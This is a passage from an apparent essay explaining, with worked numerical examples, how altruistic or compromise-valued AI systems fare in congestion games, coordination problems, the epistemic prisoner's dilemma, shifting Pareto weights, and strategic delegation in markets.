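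The farming companies could face a similar problem before a dry season, even if both systems give each other the same weight. Company 1 has a reserve of water, which system 1 can keep or use up early. System 2 then decides whether to save company 2's water or use it all. If company 2 runs out and company 1 still has its reserve, system 1 decides whether to help.

| Company 1's reserve | Company 2's water | Company 1 gets | Company 2 gets |
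|---|---|---|---|
| kept | saved | 10 | 10 |
| kept | used, no help | 10 | 6 |
| kept | used, then help | 8 | 11 |
| used early | saved | 9 | 9 |
| used early | used | 9 | 5 |

If both systems are selfish, system 1 will never help, so system 2 saves its water. System 1 has no reason to use up its reserve, and both companies get 10.

Now suppose both systems have α = 0.3. If company 2 runs out, system 1 values helping at 8.9 and not helping at 8.8, so it will help. System 2 can predict this. It values using its water and receiving help at 10.1, and saving at 10, so it would use the water. System 1 therefore expects 8.9 on its own scale if it keeps the reserve. If it uses the reserve early, system 2 has to save, and system 1 gets 9. System 1 therefore uses the reserve early, and both companies get 9 instead of the 10 that selfish systems would have got them.

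Neither system has made a mistake, and both would prefer the selfish outcome. System 1 could have secured that outcome by promising never to help, but only if system 2 had reason to believe the promise. More altruism would also solve the problem, because above α = 1/3 system 2 saves its water out of concern for company 1. Below α = 2/7, system 1 doesn't help, so both companies lose only when α is between 2/7 and 1/3.

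In *Nonmarket Transfers and Altruism* (1993), Stark finds that a rise in mutual altruism can leave both parties worse off even though they give each other more. This is a particular problem if altruism has to grow gradually. In *Altruism and the Quality of Life* (1989), Stark suggests that groups may have to endure losses before they gain, and thinks this may be one reason so many societies consist of self-interested people. A developer who raised the weight in small steps could face the same obstacle. In the three-option canal game, going from 0.15 to 0.25 could take the companies from 40 each to 28 and 33, and the developer might well give up just short of the weight at which the total reaches its maximum of 83.

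## What happens when only some of many systems care about the whole

Most of the games so far involve two systems that give each other the same weight. On a road network, thousands of route-planning systems share the streets. Some may try to minimise everyone's total travel time, while others minimise only their own passengers'.

### Two roads and the price of anarchy

Economists and computer scientists study such cases as congestion games, in which players choose among shared resources, like roads, that get slower as more players use them. *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (Youn, Jeong and Gastner, 2007) uses an example that works well with thousands of cars. Suppose 10,000 cars have to cross a river. A bridge takes one minute for every thousand cars on it, and a freeway takes 10 minutes however many cars use it.

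If every car minimises its own travel time, all of them take the bridge, because it is faster than the freeway until all 10,000 are on it. Each car then takes 10 minutes, for a total of 100,000 minutes. If half took the freeway, the rest would cross the bridge in 5 minutes and the total would fall to 75,000 minutes, the lowest possible. The price of anarchy is the total travel time in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total, which is 4/3 here. When each traveller has a negligible effect on traffic and delays rise linearly with traffic, the price of anarchy is at most 4/3 in any network of selfish travellers.

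An altruistic car also counts the delay it causes others. With x thousand cars on the bridge, crossing takes x minutes, and one more car delays each of them by a thousandth of a minute, or x minutes in all. The altruistic car therefore counts a crossing as 2x minutes, and takes the freeway once more than 5,000 cars are on the bridge. If every car does this, the traffic splits evenly and the total travel time is as low as possible.

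Here altruism also helps even if only some cars are altruistic. With 2,000 altruists, the other 8,000 cars cross the bridge in 8 minutes and the total is 84,000. The altruists lose nothing, since they would have spent 10 minutes on the bridge anyway. *Modeling and Analysis of Heterogeneous Traffic Networks with Anarchists and Socialist Traffic* (2019) gives a general formula for this network, which shows that the total reaches its minimum once half the cars are altruistic.

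### Three roads on which altruists do harm

On other networks, a mixture of fully altruistic and fully selfish travellers can do worse than selfish travellers alone, as Brown (2020) proves in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*. "Partial" in the title means that only some travellers are altruistic, not that each is partly altruistic.

The proof uses a network of three parallel roads. Suppose 5,000 of the 10,000 cars are self-driving, and the city bans self-driving cars from road C.

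| Road | Travel time | Open to |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 minutes | all cars |
| B | 2 minutes per thousand cars | all cars |
| C | 10 minutes | human drivers only |

If all the cars are selfish, the self-driving ones take road B and the human drivers take road C. Both roads take 10 minutes, so nobody gains by switching. The total travel time is 100,000 minutes, the lowest possible.

Suppose the self-driving cars become altruists. Each one on road B counts its own 10 minutes plus the 10 minutes of delay it causes others, a total of 20. Road A also takes 20 minutes and delays nobody, so the altruist has no reason to prefer B. But when an altruist moves to A, road B becomes slightly faster than C, and a human driver moves from C to B, making B as crowded as before. This can continue until all the altruists are on road A, taking 20 minutes each, and all the human drivers are on road B, still taking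 10. The total travel time is now 150,000 minutes.

The altruists are indifferent between A and B, so the original outcome is still an equilibrium, but only because of this exact tie. If road A took 19.9 minutes, the bad outcome would be the only equilibrium, with a total of 149,500.

Each altruist's calculation would be correct if nobody else changed route. The harm comes from the selfish drivers, who fill the space the altruists leave.

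### How the harm grows

Brown's theorem compares the total travel time of a mixed population of altruistic and selfish drivers with that of an all-selfish one, on networks made by joining roads end to end or side by side. If delays grow no faster than the p-th power of traffic, the mixture can multiply the total by at most 1 + pm, where m is the smaller of the altruistic and selfish shares. The limit on the increase is therefore highest when the two groups are equal in size, and it falls to zero as either share does.

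| Highest power of traffic in the delays (p) | Price of anarchy, all selfish | Possible increase with half altruists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.63 | 2 |
| 4 | 2.15 | 3 |
| 10 | 3.51 | 6 |
| 100 | 18.3 | 51 |

For any fixed mixture of altruists and selfish travellers, the possible increase grows in proportion to p, while the price of anarchy when everyone is selfish grows only in proportion to p/log p. If delays are steep enough, any mixture therefore has a worse worst case than complete selfishness. With linear delays, the mixture's worst case is sure to exceed the selfish one when between a third and two thirds of travellers are altruists. At p = 100, this range widens to about 17% to 83%.

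Brown relies on an earlier result that selfish travellers on such networks never do worse in a mixed population than in an all-selfish one, so the altruists bear the whole loss. In the three-road example, each altruist loses 10 minutes and nobody gains.

The three-road example is also harmless if all 10,000 cars give the same partial weight to the delay they cause. If that weight is one half, the self-driving cars count road B as 15 minutes, which is still better than 20 on road A, so they stay on B and the total remains 100,000. In this example, moderate concern in every system is safer than full concern in half of them.

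### When more altruists are guaranteed to help

The ban on self-driving cars on road C is essential to the three-road example. Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, prove that on networks of the kind Brown studied, more altruists never raise the total if everyone can use every route and every way of combining the road segments into a route is open.

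The second condition rules out parts of the network that behave like Braess's paradox, in which an extra road slows everyone down. *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (2025) describes a standard version in which all travellers take a new crossing road and each has a travel time of 2, although it would be only 1.5 if they split evenly between the two old routes. Hill and Brown give an example in which altruists and selfish travellers have the same four routes, but one combination of segments is closed. Total travel time rises from 4 to 5 when half the travellers become altruists.

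### Many companies in the same dilemma

Altruists can also do harm in games that don't involve roads. *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games* (Hill, Brown and Paarporn, 2024) studies large populations in which each player cooperates or defects against the population as a whole. Altruists choose whatever raises the average payoff.

With the aquifer payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, companies do better on average even if only some of their systems are altruistic. If a fraction f of the companies have altruistic systems, those systems cooperate, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1 + 2f. The altruists' own companies get 3f, so they do better than the original 1 only if f is above a third. At f = 0.2, they get 0.6 and the other companies get 1.6.

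Hill and colleagues find that altruists can lower the average only if each additional cooperator adds more to total welfare than the one before. In their example, a lone defector gets 22, mutual cooperation gives 21 each, mutual defection gives 20 each and a lone cooperator gets 1. If everyone is selfish, everyone defects and gets 20. If half the population are altruists who cooperate, they average 11 and the defectors average 21, so the overall average falls to 16. No altruist wants to stop, because with half the population cooperating, one fewer cooperator would lower the average further. The average rises above 20 only if altruists make up more than 94% of the population.

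### Fewer players, each large enough to matter

All these results assume that no single traveller makes a noticeable difference. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) studies games with a finite number of players and finds that altruism can raise or lower the price of anarchy.

In their simplest congestion games, each player chooses one road from a set open to everyone, and delays are linear. If a fraction f of players are fully altruistic and the rest are selfish, the price of anarchy is at most

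(4 − 2f)/(3 − f).

This falls from 4/3 with no altruists to 1.2 when half the players are altruists and 1 when all are. Brown's example also has linear delays and lets each traveller choose a single road, but some travellers cannot use every road.

Chen and colleagues also consider players who are all equally altruistic. Each player minimises (1 − w) times its own cost plus w times the total cost. The table combines their bounds with earlier ones they cite from Caragiannis and colleagues.

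| Game | Price of anarchy, at most | w = 0 | w = 1/2 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each player picks one road, linear delays | 4/(3 + w) | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1 |
| Each player picks a set of roads, linear delays | (5 + 4w)/(2 + w) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
| n players share the cost of facilities | n/(1 − w) | n | 2n | unlimited |
| Players build facilities with overlapping benefits | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In the cost-sharing game, altruism can make things worse even when everyone has the same amount of it. Suppose ten AI systems rent computing power and split the bill equally among the users of each data centre. One data centre costs 1 and another costs 20, and all ten systems are using the expensive one, so each pays 2. A selfish system would move to the cheap one and pay 1. But the other nine would still pay the full 20, so the total bill would rise to 21. At w = 1/2, the system's saving of 1 exactly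 offsets the increase of 1 in the total bill, so it has no reason to leave. All ten can stay where they are and pay 20 times what they need to. Selfish systems could get stuck this way only if the expensive data centre cost no more than 10.

### What decides the direction

Altruism lowers the price of anarchy when players can reach a better outcome one move at a time. On parallel roads open to everyone, an altruist who moves from a crowded road to an emptier one lowers the total immediately. In the data-centre example, the first system to move raises the total, and the benefit comes only when the others follow. Altruists give more weight to that first increase than selfish players do, so they are more likely to stay in a bad arrangement.

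Altruistic players are also more likely to stay in a good equilibrium. Chen and colleagues find that their bounds for the best equilibrium improve with altruism, even in games where the worst equilibrium gets worse. When ten players share costs, the total cost in the best equilibrium is at most 2.93 times the minimum if they are selfish, and exactly the minimum if they are fully altruistic. Altruism may therefore be more valuable if somebody can tell the players which equilibrium to choose.

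Even in the simplest games, the improvement disappears if players choose at random. Suppose ten drivers each pick one of ten identical roads, and a trip takes as many minutes as there are cars on the road. Total travel time is lowest, at 10 minutes, when each driver takes a different road. If every driver picks a road at random, the expected total is 19 minutes, and picking at random remains an equilibrium however altruistic the drivers are.

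In a mixed population, the outcome also depends on how the selfish players respond. In the three-road example they cancel the altruists' sacrifice, but their response can also leave altruists better off. *Unilateral Altruism in Network Routing Games with Atomic Players* (Azad and Musacchio, 2011) describes two large users who each have their own link to a destination. If both are selfish, each keeps diverting traffic over a high-cost connection to the other's link, until about half of all traffic takes the detour. With one set of numbers, each user's cost is about 0.6, when it could be 0.1. If one user gives both users' costs equal weight, it stops retaliating. In the best resulting equilibrium, its own cost falls to about 0.2 and the other's falls almost to zero.

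This works only if the selfish user believes the other is altruistic. The users must also be large, because negligibly small travellers on the same network would use the direct links anyway. A few companies that each direct a large fleet may therefore have more to gain from altruism than thousands of individual car owners.

### From worst cases to actual roads

No network of a given kind does worse than its worst-case bound, and if the bound is tight, some networks come arbitrarily close to it. The bound doesn't show how common those networks are. Youn and colleagues estimated the price of anarchy on models of real city streets, using delays that rise with the tenth power of traffic. For the trips they examined, it reached at most 1.30 in Boston, 1.28 in New York and 1.24 in London, although the theoretical limit for such delays is 3.51. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*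 (2026) reports a price of anarchy of exactly 1 for a model of the Amsterdam metro and 1.33 for a Braess network.

*Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (Yi and Wei, 2026) gives conditions for predicting whether altruistic vehicles will help in a particular network. Altruists either help or make no difference if every journey passes through the same series of junctions and the only choice is between parallel roads from one junction to the next. They make no difference if all routes take the same time when empty. A small number of altruists does harm if they take a long, previously unused road and lose more time by doing so than everyone else saves.

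One of Yi and Wei's examples has six roads, including a long direct one that selfish drivers don't use. When all drivers are selfish, every trip takes 13.89 units of time at equilibrium, while the direct road takes 18.30. An altruist who switches to the direct road therefore adds 4.41 to their own trip, but expects to save the other drivers at least 4.89 in total. Once those drivers adjust their routes, the saving is only 4.38, so total travel time rises slightly. It keeps rising until altruists make up about 5% of traffic, when it is still less than 0.1% higher than with no altruists. Putting a central controller in charge of all the altruistic vehicles would not help, because at equilibrium the controller also takes the other drivers' routes as given.

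Simulations with learning vehicles suggest that moderate concern for others can help on real street layouts. In *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026) simulated traffic in the German city of Ingolstadt and the French town of Provins. To measure the delay each autonomous vehicle caused, they reran the day without it. They then added that delay to the quantity the vehicle learned to minimise. In Ingolstadt, with 40% of vehicles autonomous, selfish routing raised other vehicles' travel times by 1.7%, compared with 1.1% for routing that counted the delay.

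The autonomous vehicles also had shorter journeys than when they were selfish. But when Psarou and colleagues further increased the weight on others, human drivers could gain more while the autonomous vehicles and traffic as a whole became slower. Measuring every vehicle's effect would also require four million extra simulations for 400 vehicles learning over 10,000 simulated days. Counting the delay only for the vehicles with the largest effect on traffic worked about as well.

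## Why identical values are not enough either

Some of the harm on the road networks came from selfish drivers who filled the space that altruists left. If every system has exactly the same goal, none can take advantage of another, and a prisoner's dilemma is impossible. Suppose two systems with the same utility function were in one. System 1 would rather defect alone than have both cooperate. If system 1 defected, system 2 would rather defect too than keep cooperating. Mutual defection would then have higher utility than mutual cooperation, but in a prisoner's dilemma it must have lower utility.

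Systems with the same goal can still do badly together, because they may misjudge what the others will do or disagree about the facts.

### Two buttons

In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, Regan (1980) imagines a world with only two agents, Whiff and Poof, who can each push a button. Both want only what is best overall, so each cell of the payoff table needs just one number.

| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
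|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff doesn't push** | 0 | 6 |

If Poof pushes, Whiff should push too, because 10 is better than 0. If Poof doesn't push, Whiff shouldn't either, because 6 is better than 0. The same goes for Poof. So there are two equilibria without randomising, and the agents can get stuck in the worse one, where neither pushes. Two AI systems that run neighbouring parts of a power grid could get stuck in the same way on an old control protocol, if a new one works better only when both use it.

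When all the agents have the same values, the best outcome is always one of the equilibria. If one agent changes its choice alone, it gains nothing, because no other outcome has a higher value than the best one. This holds for any number of agents and options.

The button example shows that the best result isn't guaranteed when everyone successfully does what is best given what the others do, and the proof shows that it is still possible. Regan complains that writers on utilitarianism rarely separate the question of whether the best result is guaranteed from the question of whether it is possible.

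There is also an equilibrium in which both agents choose at random, as there was for the students who stop studying. Its average result, 3.75, is even worse. With more agents, the better equilibrium can be harder to reach, as it was for the ten systems in the expensive data centre.

The proof also requires each agent to count the full difference its own choice makes. Regan considers what happens if credit is instead divided equally among those who take part. Suppose 100 agents can produce a benefit of 110 if at least 60 of them take part, and any agent that stays out produces 1 by itself. The best total is 150, with exactly 60 taking part. But an agent that joined as the 61st would get credit for 110/61, or about 1.8, which is more than the 1 it would produce alone. Even the hundredth would get 1.1, so all of them join and the total falls to 110. A developer who rewards each agent with an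 equal share of the team's success could cause this kind of waste while believing the agents had a common goal.

People seem to find the button problem easy. *Group-Based Reasons for Action* discusses High-Low, a game with the same payoffs, in which it seems obvious that both players should choose High. The paper explains this intuition by reasons that apply to the group. A player asks what the two of them should do together, and then does their part. Hayward's *Doing Our “Best”?* similarly argues that utilitarians should accept "team-reasons" as well as individual ones.

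In Regan's solution, each agent first identifies who else is willing and able to cooperate, then does its part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone outside the group will behave. One critic called an earlier version of this idea circular, because whether I am a cooperator seems to depend on whether you are, and vice versa. Regan spends two difficult chapters arguing that the idea is not circular.

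Regan also proves that no theory of the form "do the act which..." can guarantee that the agents who follow it will always do the best they can as a group. An instruction to take whichever action has the best results has this form. Choosing better values therefore cannot provide that guarantee, and a specification would also have to cover how a system works with others.

### Why miscoordination should shrink

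Hammond and colleagues define miscoordination as a failure by agents with a clear common objective to align their behaviour to achieve it. The agents must have identical preferences over outcomes. Two agents who each want the same prize for themselves don't qualify, because their preferences are only symmetric. Identical preferences are rare among people, since even teammates may care about who scores the winning point, but a developer can easily give many AI agents the same goal. The most likely case is one principal using several agents for one job.

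Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. If Whiff can announce "I will push", the problem is solved, because Whiff has no reason to lie and Poof has no reason to do anything else. Conflict and collusion are different because the agents' own goals differ from what people want, and more capable agents may pursue those goals more effectively.

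The remaining problems arise when agents can't talk in time, or when talking takes too many resources or would reveal private information. Hammond and colleagues tested one such case by fine-tuning one GPT-3.5 model on American driving rules, which tell drivers to move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, under which they move left. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. GPT-3.5 is far weaker than current models, so we can't infer much about them from this failure rate. But two stronger models trained just as firmly on different conventions could still block an ambulance if they had no time to negotiate.

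Hammond and colleagues also suggest that systems built from the same base model may find it easier to reason about one another. This would help with the buttons, since two copies that know they will choose alike can ignore the outcomes where they choose differently, and so both push. It wouldn't help them divide up work, because two identical copies that each toss a coin to choose between two jobs will still choose the same job half the time.

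### The epistemic prisoner's dilemma

Agents with the same goal can also disagree about how to achieve it. *The Epistemic Prisoner's Dilemma* (MBlume, 2009) describes two doctors who both want to save as many villagers as possible from an epidemic. One is more than 99% sure the disease is malaria, and the other is just as sure it is bird flu.

Suppose two AI systems order the medicine instead, and each is exactly 99% sure. System 1 can order 5,000 doses for malaria or 10,000 for bird flu. System 2 can order 5,000 doses for bird flu or 10,000 for malaria. Each dose of the right medicine saves one life, and the wrong medicine does nothing. A system cooperates by placing the larger order. Each cell lists the number of lives system 1 expects to save, then the number system 2 expects.

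| | System 2 cooperates | System 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **System 1 cooperates** | 10,000, 10,000 | 150, 14,850 |
| **System 1 defects** | 14,850, 150 | 5,000, 5,000 |

Defecting is dominant for both systems, so they order 5,000 doses of each medicine and save 5,000 people. If both had cooperated, they would have had 10,000 doses of each and saved 10,000 people, whichever disease it was.

The mathematics is the same as for compromise values. "Lives saved if it is malaria" and "lives saved if it is bird flu" replace the two principals' utilities, and each system gives a weight of 0.99 to one and 0.01 to the other. The threshold from the keep-or-give choice, 1/(1 + r), applies here with r = 2, so the dilemma arises whenever each system assigns a probability below 1/3 to the other's diagnosis. Two systems would cooperate if each were 60% sure of its own diagnosis, but not if each were 70%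 sure. Even a slight disagreement about the diagnosis creates a dilemma if the two orders are close enough in size.

A system that defects here believes that its choice will save more people, and that the other system would agree by its own standard once it knew the facts. Its motive isn't selfish, so more concern for others would not change its choice.

Zollman (2019), in *The theory of games as a tool for the social epistemologist*, shows that such a dilemma can arise even when people want nothing except accurate beliefs. Ann gives a 10% chance that an author will finish a series of books, and Bob gives 75%. Each wants to minimise their combined error, which is the sum of the squared distances between each person's probability and the truth (1 if the author finishes, 0 if not). Ann expects a total error of 0.60 if both keep their beliefs, 0.39 if both move to the average of 42.5%, 0.29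 if only Bob moves, and 0.71 if only she moves. She therefore expects a lower error if she keeps her belief, whatever Bob does. Bob reasons similarly, so both keep their beliefs.

Zollman proves that this happens for any two different beliefs, under a broad class of ways to measure error. Even if Ann and Bob agreed to compromise, they would have to bargain over which compromise to adopt, because each would prefer one closer to their own view.

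### Whether rational systems would disagree

The doctors' dilemma disappears if they can settle their disagreement first. Robert Aumann published a proof in 1976 that two rational agents with the same prior beliefs cannot disagree if their current opinions are common knowledge between them. Tomasik hopes that very rational agents will therefore have few lasting disputes about facts, and regards conflicts of values as the more basic problem in the long run. Systems with identical goals also have a good reason to share their evidence honestly if each knows the other's goal.

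But the theorem's conditions are hard to meet. A commenter on MBlume's post gives an example in which both doctors are competent and reason correctly. Each has evidence for their own diagnosis and misleading evidence that the other is hopeless at diagnosis, and is 99.5% sure of both conclusions. When they hear each other's opinion, each takes it as further evidence of the other's incompetence and stays about 99.5% sure of being right. AI systems from rival developers could easily be in this position if neither can inspect the other's training or data. Tomasik also notes that agents with limited time to compute may never fully converge, and that not everyone accepts that rational agents should start from the same priors.

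### Weights that follow the better forecaster

A single system that placed both medicine orders and gave the two forecasts equal weight would avoid the problem by ordering 10,000 doses of each. But when the parties' values differ as well as their beliefs, the theorem that all systems need the same compromise no longer applies. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) works out what a joint system should do in that case.

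In Critch's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second plan, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

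No fixed weights can produce this plan. If Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot always splits the cake. Below 1/3 it always gives the whole cake to Bob, and above 2/3 it always gives the whole cake to Alice. At exactly 1/3 it is indifferent between splitting the cake and giving it all to Bob, but it never gives it all to Alice. At exactly 2/3 it is indifferent between splitting the cake and giving it all to Alice, but it never gives it all to Bob.

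The weights have to change with what the robot sees. Write w₁ and w₂ for the starting weights, and P₁ and P₂ for the probabilities that the two parties gave to the robot's observations. The new weight on party 1 is

w₁P₁ / (w₁P₁ + w₂P₂).

A Pareto optimal plan maximises a weighted sum of the utilities that Alice and Bob each expect, by their own beliefs, before the robot sees the cake. Each of them counts a possible observation in proportion to how likely they think it is. What the robot does after seeing a red cake therefore contributes w₁P₁ times Alice's resulting utility plus w₂P₂ times Bob's, where w₁ and w₂ are their starting weights and P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities they gave to red. The robot can plan for red and green separately, so it should maximise that sum in each case. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, a red cake raises Alice's weight to 0.9, which is enough for her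 to get the whole cake.

Suppose the two farming companies share one system to manage a reservoir. Company 1 believes each season has an 80% chance of being dry, and company 2 believes the chance is 40%. They start with equal weights.

| What the system has seen | Weight on company 1 | Weight on company 2 |
|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| one dry season | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| two dry seasons | 0.80 | 0.20 |
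| one dry season, then a wet one | 0.40 | 0.60 |

After the first dry season, the products are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which gives weights of 2/3 and 1/3. A second dry season doubles the ratio of the weights to four to one. A wet season instead divides the ratio by three, because company 2 thought it three times as likely as company 1. The system must also judge how well a decision serves each company by that company's own beliefs, updated on the observations so far.

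The resulting plan is Pareto optimal only by the beliefs Alice and Bob start with, and those beliefs can't both be right. Each expects 27 from the bet, for a total of 54, but no way of dividing the cake gives them more than 40 together. An outsider who thought both colours equally likely would value the bet at 15 for each of them, and splitting the cake at 20 each.

### The party that loses the bet

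The rule can eventually take away almost all of a party's influence. After ten dry seasons in a row, company 2's weight would be about 0.1%. This would be harmless if the two companies had the same values, since the system would only be learning whose forecasts to trust. But company 2 has its own crops to water, and they matter just as much when its forecasts are wrong.

*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) tested the rule on an agent moving across a grid that simulates a frozen lake. Principal 1 wanted the agent to reach one goal and believed its moves always succeed. Principal 2 wanted it to reach another and believed the ice makes a fifth of moves go wrong. When the ice was not slippery, the agent first headed for principal 2's goal. Each successful move raised principal 1's relative weight by a quarter, and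 after eight such moves the agent turned towards principal 1's goal.

On a slippery lake, the first move went wrong. Principal 1 had given this outcome a probability of zero, so its weight dropped to zero and could never recover. If it had allowed even a 1% chance of slipping, a starting weight of one half would have fallen to about 5%, and later successes could have raised the weight again. A party bargaining over a shared system therefore has good reason not to be completely certain of anything.

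Desai and colleagues point out that parties who expect little from the system in future may be tempted to stop cooperating. Critch and Russell (2017) raise the same concern about contracts in *Servant of Many Masters*. The shifting weights help only if the parties remain willing to uphold the deal after it has settled their implicit bets. A guaranteed minimum weight might keep the loser from leaving, but if that minimum took effect, there would generally be another plan that both parties would have preferred at the start.

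Shifting weights can also cause systems that began with the same goal to end up with different ones. Suppose the companies ran two copies of the reservoir system in different valleys, and one valley had a dry season while the other had a wet one. Company 1's weight would rise to 2/3 in the dry valley's copy and fall to 1/4 in the wet valley's copy. The copies would have to pool their observations to keep the same goal.

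## Why principals may refuse to specify compromise values

Both farming companies would be better off if each company's system gave the other company a weight above 1/4. But each company chooses only its own system's weight, and a weight that helps the pair can hurt the company that adopts it. The principals therefore play a game of their own before their systems choose anything.

### The specification game

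Suppose each company must choose between α = 0 and α = 1/2, and the systems then play the aquifer game with the standard payoffs. A selfish system always overpumps, and a system with equal weights always cooperates. By the companies' own utilities, the results are:

| | Company 2 chooses α = 1/2 | Company 2 chooses α = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Company 1 chooses α = 1/2** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Company 1 chooses α = 0** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

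The payoffs are the same as in the original aquifer table, so choosing a selfish system is dominant for both companies, and each gets 1. Compromise values would have removed the dilemma between the systems, but the people who write the specifications now face the same dilemma.

This happens in every additively separable game where a compromise would help. A system's best choice in such a game depends only on its own weights, so company 1 can't influence system 2 by changing system 1's values. A positive α can only make system 1 act against its own company. The theorem that all systems need the same compromise also assumes separability, so it applies to games where no self-interested principal wants to adopt the compromise alone.

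Reading the other company's specification first doesn't help. If company 2 knows that company 1 has chosen equal weights, it can choose α = 0 and get 4. The systems gain nothing from seeing each other's values either, since each already has a dominant choice.

### Values that depend on the other side's values

Whether a system can see the other's values matters when its best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In Panchekha's *Solving the Prisoners' Dilemma*, players choose their utility functions before they play. Each can choose to dislike betraying a cooperator, which makes betrayal less attractive than mutual cooperation.

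In the aquifer game, such a distaste might lower a system's value for overpumping alone from 4 to 2.5. This reluctant system prefers to cooperate with a cooperator (3 versus 2.5) but to overpump against a defector (1 versus 0). If it can see that the other system is selfish, it overpumps, and each company gets 1. Two reluctant systems can both cooperate and get 3 for each company, although mutual overpumping is also an equilibrium. A company therefore risks nothing by choosing a reluctant system and may gain 2.

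No value of α has this effect in the standard aquifer game, because the greed and fear thresholds are both 1/4. But if mutual overpumping does less damage and each company gets 2 from it, a system with α = 0.4 behaves like a reluctant one.

If values are hidden, a reluctant system cooperates only if it thinks the other is at least two thirds likely to do so. But if reluctant systems did cooperate on trust, a company could get a payoff of 4 by secretly deploying a selfish one. Both companies know this, so they face the original dilemma again.

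Economists who study how firms pay their managers have found that players can change their values in a way that helps them by hurting others. Panchekha wrongly suspects that this is impossible because the other player can always keep their original values.

### Delegates with different goals from their principals

Strategic delegation means giving a delegate goals that differ from your own because of how rivals will respond. The economist John Vickers published an early analysis in 1985. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) studies owners who care only about profit but can reward their managers for sales revenue as well as profit. Each manager knows how the other is rewarded.

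Suppose the two farming companies grow the same grain. The price is 40 minus their total output, and each unit costs 10 to grow. If both managers maximise profit, each company produces 10 units, the price is 20 and each makes a profit of 100.

Now suppose owner 1 tells its manager to maximise 0.4 times profit plus 0.6 times revenue. This counts revenue in full but only 0.4 of costs, so the manager acts as if a unit cost 4. Manager 2 knows that manager 1 will produce more, expects a lower price and cuts back. Company 1 produces 14 units, company 2 produces 8, and the price is 18.

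| | Owner 2 rewards profit only | Owner 2 also rewards revenue |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner 1 rewards profit only** | 100, 100 | 64, 112 |
| **Owner 1 also rewards revenue** | 112, 64 | 72, 72 |

Company 1 earns 12 more by giving its manager a goal that the company doesn't share, and company 2 loses 36. But company 2 has the same incentive, so both companies do this and end up with 72 each. Fanti, Gori and Sodini, in *The bargaining-sales-delegation game*, call this the "typical prisoner's dilemma" of the delegation literature. They find that the dilemma can disappear when managers bargain with owners over their contracts, but a company wouldn't usually bargain with its AI system in this way.

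The weight of 0.4 on profit is Fershtman and Judd's equilibrium value for these numbers. It would be about 0.73 with ten companies in the same market and about 0.97 with a hundred. Owners have less to gain from distorting a manager's goals when each company has less influence on its rivals.

A company that adopted a compromise specification alone in this market would earn nothing. Suppose system 1 replaces manager 1 and gives equal weight to both companies' profits. It aims for a total output of 15, which maximises their combined profit, regardless of which company produces it. Company 2 expands whenever company 1 cuts back, until company 1 produces nothing and company 2 earns 225. If both systems gave equal weight to both companies' profits and shared production equally, each company would earn 112.5. As Fershtman and Judd observe, each company wants the other's manager to be cooperative,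 but not its own.

They add that rewarding a manager for a competitor's profits might be illegal, since it would help the firms collude. If both systems had compromise values, buyers would pay 25 per unit instead of 20. A compromise between two principals can be bad for everybody else, so outsiders may have good reason to welcome a refusal.

### When altruism pays for itself

When companies instead compete by setting prices for products that aren't identical, one company can charge more if the other does. Fershtman and Judd find that owners in such markets make their managers less aggressive, and that both companies earn more as a result.

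A little concern for the rival has the same effect. Suppose each company has no costs and sells 12 units minus its own price plus half its rival's price. Two selfish systems each charge 8. A system with α = 1/4 charges more because this helps the rival, and the rival's system responds by raising its own price.

| | Company 2 chooses α = 1/4 | Company 2 chooses α = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Company 1 chooses α = 1/4** | 67.5, 67.5 | 64.3, 66.9 |
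| **Company 1 chooses α = 0** | 66.9, 64.3 | 64, 64 |

Company 1 earns more with the altruistic system whatever company 2 chooses. Company 2 gains even more when only company 1 compromises, but a principal that cares only about its own earnings has no reason to mind.

Altered values can also spread without anyone planning it, if customers keep buying the systems whose owners have done best. Güth and Yaari began the formal study of such selection in 1992. In their models, individuals act rationally on their preferences, and the preferences that bring the most material success become more common. Bester and Güth (1994), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, found that altruism's survival depends on whether actions are strategic complements or substitutes. Prices are complements here, because when one company raises its price, the other does best by raising its own, while grain outputs are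 substitutes, because when one company produces more, the other does best by producing less.

DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, discuss a formula that covers both cases. Let κ measure how much one player's action helps or hurts the other. When players know each other's preferences, the weight on the other party that survives selection is

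α = κ/2.

In the pricing example κ is 1/2, so the surviving weight is 1/4. In the grain market κ is −1 and the surviving weight is negative, which means the surviving systems are spiteful. Each values a loss of 3 to its rival as much as a gain of 1 to its own company. Two such systems earn about 84 each, whereas two selfish ones would earn 100 each.

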